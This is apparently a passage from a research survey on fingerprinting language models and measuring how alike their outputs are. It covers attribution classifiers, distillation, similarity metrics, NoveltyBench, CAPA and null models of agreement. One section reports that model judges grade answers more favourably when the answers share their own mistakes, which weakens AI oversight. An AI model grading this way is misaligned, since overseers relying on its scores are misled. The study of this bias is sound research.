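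A classifier also has to handle text from models released after it was trained. Ko, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Who's Behind the Text?*, took four versions each of GPT, Claude, Gemini, Mistral and Llama, trained classifiers on the oldest version of each, and tested them on the three newer ones. Sun and colleagues' method identified the right family 99.6% of the time for the versions it was trained on and 72.0% of the time for the newer versions, compared with 20% for random guessing.

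Ko and colleagues did better with their own method, ATLAS. It adapts a language model to imitate each of the five families, rather than training a classifier to choose between them. It then checks which adapted model gives each token of a text the highest probability, and limits how much any one token can count so that a few unusual words can't decide the result. ATLAS was right 84.3% of the time on the newer versions. So part of a family's fingerprint changes with each release, but much of it carries over, which fits the finding of Desai and colleagues that current models can identify a text's developer far more often than the exact version.

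### Distilled and lightly adapted models

Modarres and colleagues tested three pairs of models in which one was distilled from the other. The models in each pair were easier to tell apart than those in any of the Llama pairs, even though distillation trains a student to imitate its teacher.

| Teacher and student | Original text | Paraphrased, then stripped |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B and Minitron 4B | 74.6% | 65.6% |
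| Gemma 2 27B and Gemma 2 2B | 77.9% | 62.8% |
| Mistral NeMo 12B and Minitron 8B | 99.6% | 83.1% |
| (Random guessing) | 50% | 50% |

The Mistral result may come from a crude difference in length or repetition. After the researchers removed the formatting and punctuation, the layout features recorded little else, yet those features alone still distinguished the two models 98.4% of the time. Such a difference is a real fingerprint, but it is weak evidence that the student gives different advice.

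A student can differ from its teacher and still resemble it more than it resembles other models. Ko and colleagues tested six students whose developers had named the teacher, with GPT, Claude and Gemini as the candidates. ATLAS identified the right teacher for all six, attributing 63.3% to 93.6% of each student's texts to that teacher. These included two students of GPT built on different base models, a Qwen and a Llama.

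Kimi K3 usually passed for Claude in the test by Desai and colleagues. The results above suggest that a classifier trained on texts by both models could probably still tell them apart, even if distillation explains the resemblance.

Much smaller changes can also leave a trace. Modarres and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B on 1,200 maths problems using LoRA, a method that trains a small update and adds it to the model's existing weights. They then made a series of slightly different copies of each model by adding between 5% and 100% of its update.

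The copies answered the same general prompts as before, most of which have nothing to do with maths. A classifier distinguished the Llama copies from the original with an average accuracy of 58% to 60%, depending on the features, and the Qwen copies with 68% to 70%. Accuracy rose with the strength of the update. Neighbouring Llama copies, such as those with 40% and 60% of the update, were almost impossible to tell apart, with accuracy of 51% to 53%. The experiment is the clearest evidence that a change in the weights alone can alter a fingerprint, because the researchers kept the base model, prompts and decoding settings the same.

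### New prompts, new languages and shorter texts

Fingerprints also appear in answers to prompts that a classifier wasn't trained on. Modarres and colleagues trained classifiers on three of their four sets of prompts and tested them on the fourth. Average accuracy was 75.5%, compared with 81.4% when the training data included all four sets. Changing the prompts lowered accuracy less than paraphrasing or stripping the answers did. Sun and colleagues had earlier found that classifiers work well on new sets of prompts.

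The researchers also translated the prompts into Persian and Chinese, and the models answered in those languages. Accuracy was slightly higher than in English, at 86.4% for Persian and 83.6% for Chinese. After paraphrasing and stripping, accuracy was still about 67% in both languages.

Recognising a model's fingerprint across languages was much harder. A classifier trained on answers in one language and tested on another was between 19.7% and 39.0% accurate, depending on the pair of languages. The researchers had to leave out the word features, the most informative group in English, because English, Persian and Chinese have different words and scripts. With prompt-neutralised embeddings, accuracy was between 44.8% and 59.5%, so part of the fingerprint doesn't depend on the words of one language.

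*MultiGhostBench* (2026), a test of attribution for long texts in several languages, gives similar results. Methods that count sequences of words scored close to zero for most pairs of training and test languages. Transfer was far better between some related languages. In one setting, F1 was 0.926 from Spanish to Italian but averaged only 0.508 for transfer to Chinese. These limits apply to classifiers trained on one language, since Desai and colleagues found that a current language model could name the major developers equally well in other languages.

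Longer texts are easier to attribute, especially after rewriting, because the remaining fingerprint consists of weak tendencies that add up over several paragraphs. Modarres and colleagues paraphrased and stripped answers of at least 400 words, then tested a classifier on them. It was right about 22% of the time with 50 words from the beginning or middle, about 27% with 50 words from the end, and about half the time with the whole answer.

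### Differences in what models say

Rewriting tests can't fully separate form from content, because no paraphraser changes all of the form and none of the content. Another approach is to vary how much freedom the prompt gives the model. Modarres and colleagues designed a set of prompts that makes this possible, with 40 prompts for each of five kinds of task. The classifier was trained only on the other three sets of prompts.

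| Task | Accuracy with all four groups of features |
|---|---|
| Arguing a case or giving advice | 95.3% |
| Creative writing | 87.8% |
| Explaining a concept | 84.7% |
| Combining four supplied notes | 39.4% |
| Rewriting a supplied passage | 35.9% |
| (Random guessing) | 12.5% |

When the prompt supplied the content, most of the fingerprint disappeared. A model can keep habits such as punctuation and connecting phrases while rewriting someone else's passage, so accuracy should have fallen less if the classifier had relied only on those habits. This suggests that many of the clues in the other tasks came from the content of the models' responses. But a supplied passage also restricts vocabulary, tone and layout, so the drop can't be entirely due to content.

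The averages also hide large differences between models. On the task of combining notes, the classifier recognised all of Claude Haiku 4.5's texts and 90% of Llama 4 Maverick's, but only 15% of GPT-4.1's. Claude and Llama may have kept strong habits even when the content was fixed. The classifier may also have chosen them too often for ambiguous texts, which would raise their scores and lower the other models' scores.

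At the opposite extreme, Kwon and Zou had models continue openings that set no subject, such as "Actually," and "Let's break this down." They also left out the chat template, the hidden formatting that marks where the user's message begins and ends.

The families tended to write about different subjects. Over half of GPT-OSS's texts were about programming (27.1%) or mathematics (24.6%). Llama wrote most often about literature (9.1%), and Qwen produced many multiple-choice exam questions. DeepSeek wrote about religion in 4.6% of its texts, compared with less than 0.05% for GPT-OSS. Rewording the texts would not remove these differences. They also help explain the 80.4% accuracy for families, because the classifier could use the subject as a clue. In ordinary use, however, the user chooses the subject, so most conversations would not show these tendencies.

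The evidence therefore suggests that fingerprints reflect content as well as surface habits. Form accounts for much of the accuracy, but models also differ in what they say when the prompt leaves them free to choose. These differences can be small but consistent. For example, two models might both compare time to a river, with one always mentioning the banks and the other always mentioning the current. A careful paraphrase would preserve that difference, and a classifier could use it.

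## What similarity scores and classifiers each detect

Two models can share most of their ideas and still be easy to tell apart. An invented example with round numbers shows how.

Suppose that models A and B both write metaphors about time. Each compares time to a river in 80% of its answers, and no other idea appears more than once. An answer from A and an answer from B share an idea only if both mention a river, which has a probability of 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. The probability is the same for two answers from one model, so switching models is no more likely to produce a different metaphor than asking the same model again. The 80% is realistic, since Schaeffer and colleagues found a river in 80.5% of the metaphors about time they collected from 15 models.

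Suppose that A opens 90% of its answers with "Certainly" and B opens only 5% that way. A simple classifier could attribute every answer that opens with "Certainly" to A and every other answer to B. It would correctly attribute 90% of A's answers and 95% of B's. With equal numbers of answers from each model, it would be 92.5% accurate using one word that has nothing to do with time.

### The highest accuracy a classifier can reach

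The example follows a general rule about the total variation distance, which measures how much two probability distributions differ:

TV = ½ × Σ |P(x) − Q(x)|

Here P(x) and Q(x) are the probabilities that the two models produce x, and the sum covers every possible x. The distance is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they never produce the same thing. For two equally common sources, the rule is:

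best possible accuracy = ½ + ½ × TV

The best classifier always names the model more likely to have produced x, so its accuracy is half the sum, over every x, of the larger of P(x) and Q(x). The larger of two numbers is their average plus half the gap between them. The averages sum to 1 and the half-gaps sum to TV, so the accuracy is ½ × (1 + TV). *Mimic and Classify* (2018), a paper on statistical testing, gives the same rule in terms of errors and calls it folklore, meaning that it is widely known in the field.

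For the opening word, the gap is 0.85 both for "Certainly" and for anything else, so TV is 0.85 and the best accuracy is 92.5%. For the ideas, TV is only 0.2, and the river adds nothing to it because both models use it equally often. A classifier given only the idea would be right at most 60% of the time. With both clues, the best accuracy is 94% if the opening doesn't depend on the idea, barely more than with the opening word alone.

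This version of the rule applies only when the sources are equally common. *Generalized Bhattacharyya and Chernoff upper bounds on Bayes error using quasi-arithmetic means* (2014) gives a version for unequal shares, which multiplies each distribution by its source's share of the texts. If one of two models wrote 90% of the texts, a classifier that always names that model is right 90% of the time, even if both models write identically.

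The same rule gives a lower bound on TV. If a classifier reaches accuracy a, TV is at least 2a − 1. Sun and colleagues told ChatGPT and DeepSeek apart with 97.2% accuracy, so the TV between the two models' outputs is at least 0.944. Jiang and colleagues found an average cosine similarity of 0.81 between DeepSeek and a slightly later version of the same ChatGPT model. Both numbers can be right because TV counts every difference in the text, including ones no reader would care about.

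Small differences in habit are also easier to detect in longer texts. Suppose that one model uses a semicolon in 60% of its sentences and another does so in 40%. From a single sentence, a classifier can identify the source with 60% accuracy. If the sentences are independent and the classifier picks the first model whenever most of them contain a semicolon, accuracy rises to about 85% with 25 sentences and 98% with 101, though hardly any reader would notice the difference. This helps explain why accuracy kept rising with length in the tests by Sun and colleagues.

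Statisticians use classifiers in this way to test whether two samples come from the same distribution. Lopez-Paz and Oquab (2016) show in *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests* that if the samples do, accuracy on n test items will average 50%, with a standard deviation of about 1/(2√n). For 2,000 texts that is 1.1 percentage points, so an accuracy of 53% would be good evidence of a difference. But 53% only implies a total variation distance (TV) of at least 0.06, so the evidence can be strong even when the difference is tiny. To identify the difference, Lopez-Paz and Oquab recommend looking at which features the classifier relies on and which items it labels most confidently.

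Low accuracy is harder to interpret. In *Better-Than-Chance Classification for Signal Detection*, Rosenblatt and Benjamini (2016) ran simulations in which tests that use classification accuracy missed real differences more often than standard statistical tests did. The causes they examine include counting only right and wrong answers and using the data inefficiently.

### What people mean by similar

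For cosine similarity, what matters is whether the score tracks what a reader would call similar. Qiu and colleagues tested this with 25 metrics in five groups:

- Semantic metrics compare what two responses say. They include embedding similarity and the overlap in their words.
- Lexical metrics compare vocabulary, such as how varied or how common the words are.
- Syntactic metrics compare grammar, such as the mix of nouns, verbs and other parts of speech.
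- Structural metrics compare length, paragraphs, headers and lists.
- Stylistic and presentational metrics compare features such as readability, emotion, punctuation, bold text, and stock openings and closings.

Sentence-level matching finds, for each sentence in one response, the most similar sentence in the other by cosine similarity, and averages these best scores. It then does the same in the other direction and combines the two averages with a harmonic mean, which stays low if either average is low. If a short answer's sentences score 0.9 on average against a long answer, but the long answer's sentences score only 0.6 against the short one, the result is 2 × 0.9 × 0.6 / (0.9 + 0.6) = 0.72. BLEU, a metric from machine translation, measures how many sequences of one to four words two texts share.

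The researchers then compared the metrics with people's ratings of 90 pairs of responses. The table gives rank correlations for six of the metrics. A correlation of 1 would mean that the metric puts the pairs in the same order as the raters.

| Metric | Judged meaning | Judged form | Overall similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence-level matching | 0.606 | 0.263 | 0.593 |
| BLEU | 0.538 | 0.325 | 0.608 |
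| Embedding similarity | 0.417 | 0.140 | 0.400 |
| Difference in length | 0.217 | 0.412 | 0.196 |
| Whether both or neither use lists | 0.161 | 0.590 | 0.205 |
| Whether both or neither have a stock opening | 0.031 | −0.007 | 0.069 |

Embedding similarity is only a moderate guide to whether two responses mean the same thing. Matching individual sentences with the same embedding model worked better, so part of the problem seems to be representing a whole response as a single vector. That vector mostly captures the response's theme, and two responses can share a theme while making different claims.

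In the pair that scored 0.852, for example, both responses explain what a linear graph is, which in mathematics is a chain of points joined by lines. One correctly states that the two end points each have one neighbour. The other defines a linear graph as one where every point has two neighbours, which would make it a loop, and then gives an example that contradicts this definition.

Embedding similarity had a correlation of 0.140 with judged form, which isn't statistically significant. People noticed the use of lists most when judging form, and embedding similarity was only weakly related to that. StyleDistance, an embedding trained to represent writing style, had a higher correlation with judged form, 0.509.

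This may seem to conflict with the finding by Modarres and colleagues that removing formatting and punctuation made embeddings less useful for identifying models. But a classifier can rely on the few entries of an embedding that reflect formatting, even if they barely affect the cosine similarity. (The two studies also used different embedding models.)

With only 90 pairs, it isn't certain which metric correlates more strongly with judged meaning. The 95% confidence intervals for the correlations overlap, running from 0.220 to 0.586 for embedding similarity and from 0.462 to 0.722 for sentence-level matching. The researchers had also left out pairs with extremely high or low embedding similarity, which tends to weaken that metric's correlation in particular.

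The raters also disagreed about meaning. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, was 0.606 for form but only 0.329 for meaning. When raters saw a pair for a second time, they gave the same rating for meaning in 19 of 24 cases and were never off by more than one point, so carelessness doesn't explain the disagreement. They seem to have had stable but different ideas of what counts as saying the same thing, which means no metric can agree with all of them.

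### How alike models are on each measure

Qiu and colleagues also used the 25 metrics to compare models. They removed instructions about style and format from 279 prompts, so that these wouldn't make the answers look alike, then collected at least 30 usable answers to each prompt from each of 18 models. Fifteen are fairly small models with downloadable weights, three from each of five families. The other three, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and GPT-5.4 Nano, are also lightweight, so the results may not hold for the largest models.

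The metrics have different units, so a gap of 0.1 in one can't be compared with a gap of 0.1 in another. To put them on one scale, the researchers define a normalised similarity:

N = (random distance − inter-model distance) / (random distance − intra-model distance)

The intra-model and inter-model distances are averages over pairs of answers to the same prompt, and the random distance comes from pairs drawn from all prompts and models. N is 1 if answers from different models are as close to each other as answers from the same model, and 0 if they are as far apart as random pairs.

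For embedding similarity, the three distances are 0.895 (random), 0.176 (inter-model) and 0.101 (intra-model). N is therefore (0.895 − 0.176) / (0.895 − 0.101) = 0.719 / 0.794, or about 0.906. Qiu and colleagues report 0.905, and the difference is presumably due to rounding in the published distances.

| Metric | Same model | Different models | Random pairs | N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding similarity | 0.101 | 0.176 | 0.895 | 0.905 |
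| Sentence-level matching | 0.263 | 0.321 | 0.559 | 0.805 |
| Use of lists | 0.072 | 0.161 | 0.368 | 0.700 |
| Length in characters | 486 | 1,511 | 2,296 | 0.433 |
| BLEU | 0.837 | 0.939 | 0.992 | 0.341 |
| Use of headers | 0.080 | 0.404 | 0.507 | 0.242 |
| Stock opening | 0.068 | 0.324 | 0.357 | 0.115 |

Embedding similarity has the highest N of all 25 metrics. Qiu and colleagues conclude that models say similar things in different words. The BLEU distances show how much the wording differs. Subtracting them from 1 gives an average overlap in wording of 0.163 for two answers from the same model, 0.061 for answers from different models and 0.008 for random pairs. Different models share some wording, but only a little more than a third as much as a model shares with itself.

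Stock openings play the role in real answers that "Certainly" plays in the invented example. In 6.8% of pairs of answers from the same model, one answer has a stock opening and the other doesn't. For pairs from different models, the figure is 32.4%. Yet whether two responses differed in this way had almost no correlation with how similar people found them, even in form. A classifier could use the opening to tell some models apart, but readers comparing two answers seem to pay little attention to it.

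As the researchers acknowledge, N needs to be read with care because it can change even when the models are as far apart as before. If each model in the study repeated itself more, so that the intra-model embedding distance fell from 0.101 to 0.05, N would drop to 0.719/0.845, or about 0.85. A reader might think that the models had grown apart, when each had only become more repetitive. Qiu and colleagues therefore use the raw distances to compare older models with newer ones.

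The random pairs also inflate N for metrics that depend on the topic, such as embedding similarity, because they mostly answer different prompts. This is the comparison that Schaeffer and colleagues criticise in *Artificial Hivemind*. If the reference distance were 0.3 instead of 0.895, perhaps because it came from different ideas about the same topic, N would be 0.124/0.199, or about 0.62. An N of 0.905 doesn't mean that models are 90.5% alike. The raw distances show a clearer difference between models, with answers from different models about 1.7 times as far apart as answers from the same model.

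N is distorted in the opposite direction for habits that don't depend on the prompt. With 18 models, a random pair nearly always comes from two different models. If the prompt doesn't affect a habit, random pairs will be about as far apart as pairs from different models, and N will be close to 0 whether the models differ a lot or barely. Qiu and colleagues note that random pairs aren't a strict upper limit for such metrics, and they treat N as a rough ranking. The 0.115 for stock openings shows that they depend far more on the model than on the prompt. The 6.8% and 32.4% are the evidence that the difference is large.

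### Language models as judges

One alternative is to have a language model judge whether two answers say the same thing. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) includes instructions for such a judge to decide whether someone who has read the first response would learn anything substantially new or different from the second. Researchers can instruct a judge to ignore wording and layout, which they can't do with an ordinary similarity score.

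Schaeffer and colleagues object that it is circular to use a language model to rate the similarity of language models' outputs. They cite earlier studies in which judges preferred text that resembled their own, and ratings changed with the wording of the instructions and the choice of judge. If all models have the same blind spots, a judge might also treat two answers as different because of a distinction that doesn't matter to people, or miss one that does.

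The objection is strongest for vague questions, such as how similar two essays are on a scale from 1 to 5. It is weaker for narrow questions whose answers anyone can check, such as what a metaphor compares time to. Schaeffer and colleagues themselves had Claude record this. Sorting longer answers by their core idea falls in between, because the judge has to decide which of several points is the main one. Researchers can guard against errors by having people label a sample of the same answers and reporting how often the judge agrees with them.

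### Counting distinct ideas

Another option is to train a classifier on human judgements of whether two answers differ in a way that matters. Unlike in attribution, the classifier compares two answers and doesn't have to identify the source of either.

Zhang, Diddee and colleagues (2025), in *NoveltyBench*, define two answers as functionally equivalent unless a user who has seen one would probably benefit from seeing the other. Two stories with the same plot but different character names count as equivalent. The researchers labelled 1,100 pairs of model outputs by this standard, trained DeBERTa, a small language model, on 1,000 of them and tested it on the other 100.

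The classifier's AUC was 0.81, meaning that it scores a randomly chosen pair the researchers labelled equivalent above a randomly chosen pair they labelled different 81% of the time. Guessing would give 50%. BLEU and two other standard text-similarity metrics did worse, as did two OpenAI models fine-tuned on the same labels. Cosine similarity reached about 73% in the reanalysis by Schaeffer and colleagues, but that test used other prompts and labels from Claude, so it is only weak evidence that the trained classifier is better.

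With an AUC of 0.81, the classifier still makes many mistakes. The paper gives its accuracy as 79% in the main text and 71.0% in the appendix, and with only 100 test pairs, either figure could easily be off by several points. One of the researchers labelled the data, so the classifier may have learned one person's view of what counts as new. The training data consists of model outputs with human labels, although Schaeffer and colleagues describe it as human-written. It is therefore unclear how well the classifier works on text written by people, which matters for any comparison between people and models.

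To count distinct ideas, Zhang and colleagues sample ten of a model's answers to a prompt and sort them into groups one at a time. They use the classifier to compare each new answer with a random member of every existing group. The answer goes in the first group whose member the classifier labels equivalent, or starts a new group if there is no match. The model's score for that prompt is the number of groups.

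Errors can build up in this procedure. Suppose all ten answers express the same idea, but the classifier wrongly calls one in five equivalent pairs different. If its errors are independent, it will sort the ten answers into about two groups on average. The opposite error merges answers that are different. Small differences between scores are therefore hard to interpret, particularly near the bottom of the scale.

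The benchmark has 1,100 prompts, including "Tell me a riddle" and real requests from WildChat. In ten answers to a prompt, GPT-4o gave an average of 2.88 distinct ones, Gemini 2.0 Pro 2.25 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 1.76. Asked five times for the best car of 2023, GPT-4o recommended the Toyota RAV4 Hybrid every time. These models are old now, but they are from the same period as those in *Artificial Hivemind*, and the results support that paper's claim that individual models repeat themselves. The benchmark doesn't use cosine similarity or a threshold of 0.8, so the objections to those don't apply to it.

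Llama 3.2 1B, a tiny model, had the highest count of distinct answers, 6.74. Zhang and colleagues also calculate a utility score. They give no credit for repeats, use a reward model to rate the quality of each new answer, and give later answers less weight because a user may have stopped asking by then. Llama 3.2 1B scored 2.81 out of 10, below GPT-4o's 3.27. Much of the Llama model's variety apparently came from answers that weren't very good, so being bad at the task can raise a model's count of distinct answers.

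*NoveltyBench* measures repetition within each model, but its classifier could also compare answers from different models. It would then estimate how often a second chatbot offers something that a user of the first would benefit from seeing. That estimate would be much closer to the worry behind *Artificial Hivemind* than an average cosine similarity is.

### How to test a metric

In *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Natural Language Generation*, Tevet and Berant (2020) tested whether diversity metrics measure what they should. They took sets of texts whose diversity they already knew and checked whether each metric could recover it.

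In one study, crowd workers wrote five responses to a prompt, making the content as different as possible. They then picked one of their responses and rephrased it five times, keeping the content the same. In one example, somebody asks what they missed in the first 20 minutes. The set with varied content includes "Pretty much everything" and "Why do you even care?", while the set with the same content includes "Not much" and "It was pretty dull". Both sets use varied words, so a metric that only measures wording probably can't distinguish them well.

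Tevet and Berant repeated this for three tasks, with 200 sets per task, and found the cutoff on each metric that best separated the varied sets from the rephrased ones. Each set also received ten diversity ratings from other workers.

| Metric | Story endings | Replies to Reddit comments | Completions of three words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of word sequences that are unique | 77% | 67% | 68% |
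| Cosine similarity of Sentence-BERT embeddings | 90% | 79% | 81% |
| Ratings by people | 95% | 81% | 89% |
| (Random guessing) | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Embeddings were clearly better than counts of word sequences, and people were better still, though only slightly for the replies. But some of the embeddings' success came from wording, because people who write about different things also use different words. Tevet and Berant therefore selected half of a larger collection so that variety in wording no longer predicted variety in content. All the neural metrics, including the embeddings, did substantially worse on that half.

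In their other test, Tevet and Berant varied a language model's temperature instead of asking people to write. The counts of word sequences followed the temperature more closely than people's ratings did. They take this as a hint that temperature mostly changes a text's wording. If so, a researcher who used only a word-based metric could raise the temperature, see the score improve and wrongly conclude that the output contained more ideas.

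These results come from single sentences and from embedding models that are more than six years old, so the exact percentages are weak evidence about current metrics. The method is still good, but Schaeffer and colleagues point out that nobody has applied it at the scale of today's claims, with open-ended prompts from real users, current embedding models and many responses to each prompt. The human study by Qiu and colleagues uses such prompts and a current embedding model, but has only 90 pairs.

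A proper validation of a similarity metric would have to vary content and style separately. It should include pairs of answers that express the same idea in very different styles, and pairs that express different ideas in the same style. A metric meant to measure shared ideas should give the first kind high scores and the second kind low scores. The test should also include human-written text, since a metric that only works on chatbot prose can't be used to compare chatbots with humans.

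Raters also need a clear question. Qiu and colleagues had raters score meaning from 1 to 5, and the raters often disagreed. A more specific question might help, such as whether the second answer would be useful to someone who had read the first. Tevet and Berant found in a pilot that people give low diversity ratings to sets of poor answers even when the answers are varied, so they had raters first judge the quality of one answer, then told them to ignore quality when rating diversity.

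Researchers should also base any similarity cutoff on these human judgements. A cutoff of 0.8 would be meaningful if, for a given kind of prompt, human raters found that nine in ten pairs scoring above it shared an idea.

Reliable labels for ideas would also make classifiers more useful for studying convergence. A classifier trained on full texts can reach high accuracy through stock openings and semicolons, but one given only the idea behind each answer can't use those cues. In the invented example, the ideas-only classifier would be right at most 60% of the time, and the same labels would show that 64% of pairs share an idea. These numbers would no longer seem to contradict each other, because both would be about ideas.

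## How much agreement to expect from independent models and from people

Agreement between models is easy to count when they answer multiple-choice questions or assign labels such as "hire" or "reject", and fairly easy when they make single factual claims. It is harder to count for metaphors, because deciding whether two metaphors express the same idea takes judgement. The easier cases avoid the problems with embeddings, but they still need a baseline, because unrelated models will agree whenever they are both right.

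### Agreement from being right

Suppose two models each answer 90% of a set of true-or-false questions correctly and make their mistakes independently. Both are right on 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the questions. Both are wrong on another 1%, where they give the same answer because only one wrong answer is possible, so they agree on 82%. Two independent models that are right half the time would agree on only 50%. Raw agreement therefore rises as models improve, even if the models have nothing in common except being good at the task.

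The usual correction subtracts the expected agreement and divides by the largest excess that was possible:

adjusted agreement = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected)

A score of 0 means the models agree as often as independent models would, and 1 means they always agree. If the two models above agreed on 91% of the questions, they would score (0.91 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.5.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, adapted this correction to language models. An earlier measure by Geirhos and colleagues recorded only whether each model was right, so two models that were always wrong in different ways got a perfect score. The new measure, CAPA (Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement), takes into account which option each model prefers and how strongly. It uses the formula above with these two quantities:

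observed = average over questions of Σ p₁(o) × p₂(o)

expected = p̄₁ × p̄₂ + (1 − p̄₁) × (1 − p̄₂) × average of 1/(n − 1)

p₁(o) and p₂(o) are the probabilities that the two models give to option o, and the sum covers all the options for a question. p̄ is the average probability that a model gives to the correct option, and n is the number of options. The last factor appears because independent models that are both wrong may choose different wrong answers. With four options and two models that each put all their probability on one option and are right 90% of the time, the expected agreement is 0.81 + 0.01/3, or about 81.3%.

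Goel and colleagues applied CAPA to 130 models from a public Hugging Face leaderboard, using two collections of hard multiple-choice questions. They sorted the models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in its group. More accurate models made more similar mistakes, even after CAPA's correction for accuracy. The trend was stronger among models trained to follow instructions. Comparing only models from different developers reduces the influence of shared ancestry, but it doesn't rule out that some were distilled from another company's models.

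CAPA uses probabilities, so it also depends on how confident the models are. Two identical models that gave the correct answer a probability of 0.6 on every true-or-false question would have an observed agreement of 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52 and the same expected agreement, so they would score 0. If stronger models are more confident, that could raise their scores. But Goel and colleagues found consistent trends with other similarity measures, so confidence probably isn't the whole explanation.

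Shared mistakes matter when one model grades another. Goel and colleagues had nine models judge free-form answers to exam questions without seeing the correct solutions. Qwen2.5 72B accepted 71% of the answers by its smaller relative Qwen2.5 7B and 67% of those by Llama 3.1 70B, even though the Llama model got 51% right on the multiple-choice version and the smaller Qwen model got 41%. All nine judges gave higher scores to models that made mistakes like their own. After controlling for accuracy, the correlation between score and similarity of mistakes was still between 0.35 and 0.65. Choosing a judge from a different family therefore doesn't guarantee impartial grading.

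### Questions that are hard for every model

Adjusting for accuracy isn't enough if some questions are harder than others. Suppose that 80% of the true-or-false questions are so easy that both models always get them right, and that each model guesses on the other 20%. Each is then right 90% of the time. They agree on all the easy questions and half of the hard ones, or 90% in total, which gives an adjusted agreement of (0.90 − 0.82) / 0.18, or about 0.44. This score makes the models look strongly connected, even though they guess independently on the hard questions.

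*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) argues that excess agreement always depends on the choice of null model, meaning the assumptions about how independent models would behave, and on the choice of models and questions to compare.

Their own null model comes from item response theory, which psychologists use to analyse exams:

probability that model j answers question i correctly = Φ(aᵢθⱼ + dᵢ)

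Model j has ability θⱼ. Question i has two parameters, dᵢ for how easy it is and aᵢ for how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones. Φ, the cumulative normal distribution, converts any number into a probability. For a model with ability 1 and a question with a = 1, the probability of a correct answer is about 98% if d is 1 and 50% if d is −1. Under the null model, each model succeeds or fails independently once ability and difficulty are fixed.

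Jo and colleagues estimate these parameters from the models' answers, then subtract the predicted probability of a correct answer from each result, counting a correct answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. If two models both fail a question that each had a 90% chance of getting right, both have a remainder of −0.9. The researchers then calculate the correlation between the remainders of each pair of models. A positive correlation means the two succeed and fail together more often than ability and difficulty predict.

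They tested this on two public collections of results. HELM has 72 models, including the GPT and Claude families, and 14,042 questions in 57 subjects. The Hugging Face collection has 451 models, mostly with downloadable weights, and 11,994 harder questions. The language models agreed considerably more than expected under each of three null models that leave out question difficulty, including the one from Goel and colleagues. Adding difficulty greatly reduced this excess, and some pairs went from a strongly positive correlation to a slightly negative one. On HELM, adding difficulty could change the conclusion from convergence to no convergence.

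This result casts more doubt on the amount of excess agreement that Goel and colleagues measured than on their finding that agreement rises with capability. Jo and colleagues didn't test whether that trend remains once the null model includes difficulty. Goel and colleagues had considered difficulty, and found that models were only slightly more similar on harder questions. But the later null model corrects for it more finely, with separate parameters for every question.

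A more detailed null model isn't necessarily better, because a sufficiently detailed one can explain any agreement. For example, three models can produce only eight patterns of right and wrong answers to a question. A null model with eight types of question, one for each pattern, would reproduce any set of results exactly and leave no excess agreement. Jo and colleagues prove this for any number of models. When they gave each model up to 64 abilities instead of one, the unexplained correlations shrank towards zero in both collections.

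Whether the null model should account for a question's difficulty depends on why the question is hard. If it needs a long calculation, even independent models will tend to fail it. If it is hard because the same wrong answer appears all over the web, a study of convergence should detect the shared failure. The formula treats both questions the same way, so the researcher has to decide which kinds of difficulty the null model should account for.

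### The choice of models

The other problem is that the difficulty estimates come from the models themselves. If all the models in a comparison fail a question, the method treats the question as hard, even if they failed because they share a weakness. When Jo and colleagues analysed only OpenAI's models from HELM, they found almost no excess agreement, although these models probably have similar architectures and training. The excess agreement among OpenAI's models appeared only when they added models from other developers, some of which succeeded where OpenAI's had failed.

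They repeated the test with 57 small programs that they trained to identify people who earn more than $50,000 a year. Forty used the same technique, the random forest, so they should have made similar mistakes, but they seemed unconnected when the researchers analysed only those forty. The expected similarity appeared as the researchers added programs of other types, and finally 25 artificial ones whose successes and failures were random.

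The result shows that a narrow set of models can hide convergence. A researcher could also exaggerate convergence by adding models that fail at random. These make every question look about equally hard, so question difficulty seems to explain less of the agreement between competent models.

Jo and colleagues therefore can't say whether the HELM models are independent or so alike that the method can't detect the similarity. The results for the Hugging Face collection are clearer. When Jo and colleagues allowed each model two abilities instead of one, the models formed two groups. These largely matched the models' makers and families rather than different strengths, such as mathematics or reading. They conclude that there is some real convergence in this collection. But groups that follow family lines also mean that families differ in which questions they get wrong, so this is weak evidence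 for a single "hivemind".

They recommend choosing several reasonable null models in advance and reporting whether the conclusion holds for all of them. This would be harder for free text, where they say it isn't clear what a suitable null model would be. Schaeffer and colleagues' baseline for embedding similarity is one attempt, but it too depends on the models and prompts used to compute it.

### Rejection by every model

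Agreement between models can matter even when it has an innocent explanation. If ten employers use identical models that each reject half of all applicants, half of the people who apply to all ten will get ten rejections. If the models instead decide independently, about one in a thousand will (0.5¹⁰).

Gorecki and Hardt (2025), in *Monoculture or Multiplicity*, tested two opposing fears about such decisions. One is that models are so alike that they always reject the same people. The other, known as multiplicity, is that equally accurate models disagree so much that a person's outcome depends on which one the decision-maker happens to use. They gave 50 language models six prediction tasks, with four versions of the prompt. The models were similar but rarely all rejected the same person, and rewording the prompt changed some of a single model's predictions.

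*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) reports that hiring algorithms recommended rejecting 4% of people who applied to ten positions from all ten, more than chance would predict. This is compatible with Gorecki and Hardt's result, since universal rejection can be rare and still happen more often than it would by chance.

How alarming the 4% is depends on how often the algorithms reject people. If each independently rejected half of its applicants, about 0.1% of applicants would be rejected by all of them, but if each rejected 70%, about 2.8% would. Applicants also differ in how qualified they are, just as questions differ in difficulty, so some would be rejected by every algorithm even if the algorithms had nothing in common.

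### Readers who were given no task

A null model can't show whether models agree more than people do. Wenger and Kenett gave people and models the same creativity tests to compare agreement within each group. Nakayashiki and Watanabe (2026), in *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers*, object to this kind of design because shared instructions may make people more alike than they normally are.

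The researchers used highlights people had made for their own purposes on a social reading platform that one of the researchers operates. The platform doesn't show other readers' highlights on the page by default, so readers probably weren't copying each other. The data cover 120 web documents and 2,523 sets of highlights. Eighteen models from 11 developers ranked every sentence in the same documents by importance, and the researchers kept each model's top 20%. They included only readers who had highlighted at least that many sentences, and randomly sampled that many of each reader's highlights.

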